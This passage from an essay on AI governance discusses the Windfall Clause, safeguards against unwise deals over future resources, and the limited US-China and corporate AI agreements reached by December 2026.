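Companies could make similar pledges. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would earn such profits. The expected cost of signing would be low, because most companies would never have to pay.

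In one illustration, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output. It would owe 1% of profits between that level and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them, and one with profits equal to 30% about 39%.

The clause fixes how much a company must give but can leave open who receives the money and how they spend it. It could fail if the company moved its profits elsewhere, or if a government took over the company and ignored the promise. It also covers only money, and a company that controlled superintelligence might have a great deal of power that never appeared in its accounts.

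The proposal led to further research, including Bova and colleagues' model of how such donations affect a race, but no leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead.

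OpenAI didn't give up on sharing altogether, since its nonprofit can still gain a great deal if the company succeeds. But it removed the limit on investors' returns before that limit had ever applied. Outsiders who had counted on the limit couldn't stop the change by themselves, which suggests that the beneficiaries of a pledge need a right to enforce it.

### Caps, tests and grounds for voiding a deal

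Moorhouse proposes several safeguards against unwise deals, mainly with private individuals in mind. Some of them would work less well between states.

One is a cap on how much anyone can commit. If nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, even a terrible deal would leave them with 90% of it. If two states in a race adopted the same cap, the winner could hand over at most 10%, which is still valuable, as the table above indicates. But while an individual with secure property rights keeps whatever she doesn't stake, a state that loses the race may keep only what the treaty guarantees, so a low cap could hurt the side that most needs protection.

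Another safeguard is to let people sign only if they can show that they understand the deal. Moorhouse admits that it would be hard to agree on a test, since people already disagree about the standard of consent for euthanasia and organ donation. Because no one could make a president take a test, a treaty could instead require each country's legislature to hear independent assessments before voting, and to state in writing what it believed the country was giving up. This would take time that the negotiators might not have.

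A treaty could also let a judge cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties signed it. Courts can already release people from some contracts signed under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but usually not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse would consider broader grounds for deals about future resources. The parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether to cancel a deal.

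It is hard to tell a real mistake from the regret of someone who lost a fair gamble, and the winner of the race would have a strong motive to find a mistake in the treaty. If both sides think there is a 20% chance that an equal split will be cancelled and the winner will take everything, the value of the treaty to each side falls from 5,000 units to about 2,290 with logarithmic utility, but only to about 4,445 with square-root utility.

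The states could reduce this danger by limiting what the judge may change. For example, the judge could replace a badly drafted rule about orbits but couldn't alter the guaranteed minimum. Each side could also deposit a record of its reasoning when it signed, so that the judge would have evidence of what that side knew at the time.

### Principles prepared in advance

People can also write drafts before any government is ready to sign them. In 1859, the Swiss businessman Henri Dunant saw thousands of wounded soldiers left without care after the Battle of Solferino. He published proposals in a book three years later, a committee of five took them up, and twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

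Delegates with only a month to decide how to govern an intelligence explosion would probably borrow whatever good text they could find, so researchers could start preparing it now. They could draft definitions, inspection methods and several ways to divide resources, without choosing one. They could also list outcomes that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as a dictator nobody could ever remove.

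Drafts don't bind anyone, and principles can attract support because they are vague. Everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity without agreeing to give anything up. South Africa's constitutional principles had more force because a court could reject a constitution that broke them. Two rivals would need to agree on a similar judge, or each would interpret the principles in its own favour.

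### Dividing power before deciding its purposes

The diplomat could also divide her treaty by subject. Moorhouse suggests limiting early deals to who owns resources and leaving out plans for how to use them. The two states would settle ownership early because it becomes harder to agree on once they know who has won. They would wait to decide how to use the resources, since that becomes easier as they learn more.

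Some uses would still need rules from the start. A state could build weapons in its half, or do something there that the rest of the world regarded as a terrible wrong. Moorhouse therefore considers restricting harmful uses, and the restrictions might apply even to someone who owned the resources outright. The list of forbidden uses would have to be short, because a long one would decide most of the resources' purposes early.

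An equal split between governments also leaves open who holds power inside each country. If one ruler controls a country's half and nobody can remove him, he alone can decide how it is used. A treaty could try to prevent this by protecting elections or other ways of changing a government. But China probably wouldn't accept a requirement for competitive elections, and the United States probably wouldn't let China judge whether American elections were fair. The two countries might have to settle for a weaker rule, such as protecting people's right to leave one system and join the other.

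### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China had agreed on very little about AI before 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), they held talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

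The United States and China began to talk again in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, the two governments said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which mention only one further meeting, due in or by November.

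Even the incident channel needed more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allowed. He thought cooperation was harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

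Before the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and added that this had nothing to do with the competition over AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week.

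The promise about military operations is fragile. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it will work in practice. Trump also said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

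The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific, but it covers companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes its commitments as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced several dates for putting the accord into practice. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

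None of these agreements is a long-term settlement. They don't divide resources, guarantee the loser a share or forbid anyone to claim resources in space. The rule on military operations concerns how states use AI in war, so a country could involve a human in every decision and still impose its will on all the others.

They don't provide a procedure for reaching a settlement later, either. The dialogue comes closest, because it gives officials a reason to keep meeting. But the two governments haven't said it will cover the division of power, and they haven't announced any event that would require them to negotiate or any fallback if the meetings stop. The accord has deadlines, but only for the companies' audits and controls.

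Parts of these agreements could still help with a later procedure. If the two countries shared their testing methods, they might more easily agree that an intelligence explosion had begun. Auditors inside the American companies could be among the first to notice that AI was doing most of the research, if someone asked them to look for this and let them report it. The incident channel could carry an invitation to an emergency convention.

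Reporters expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the diplomat couldn't get her treaty onto the agenda there, she could ask for something much smaller, such as a written promise to hold talks on the long-term settlement once AI crosses an agreed threshold and to make no exclusive claims in space before then.
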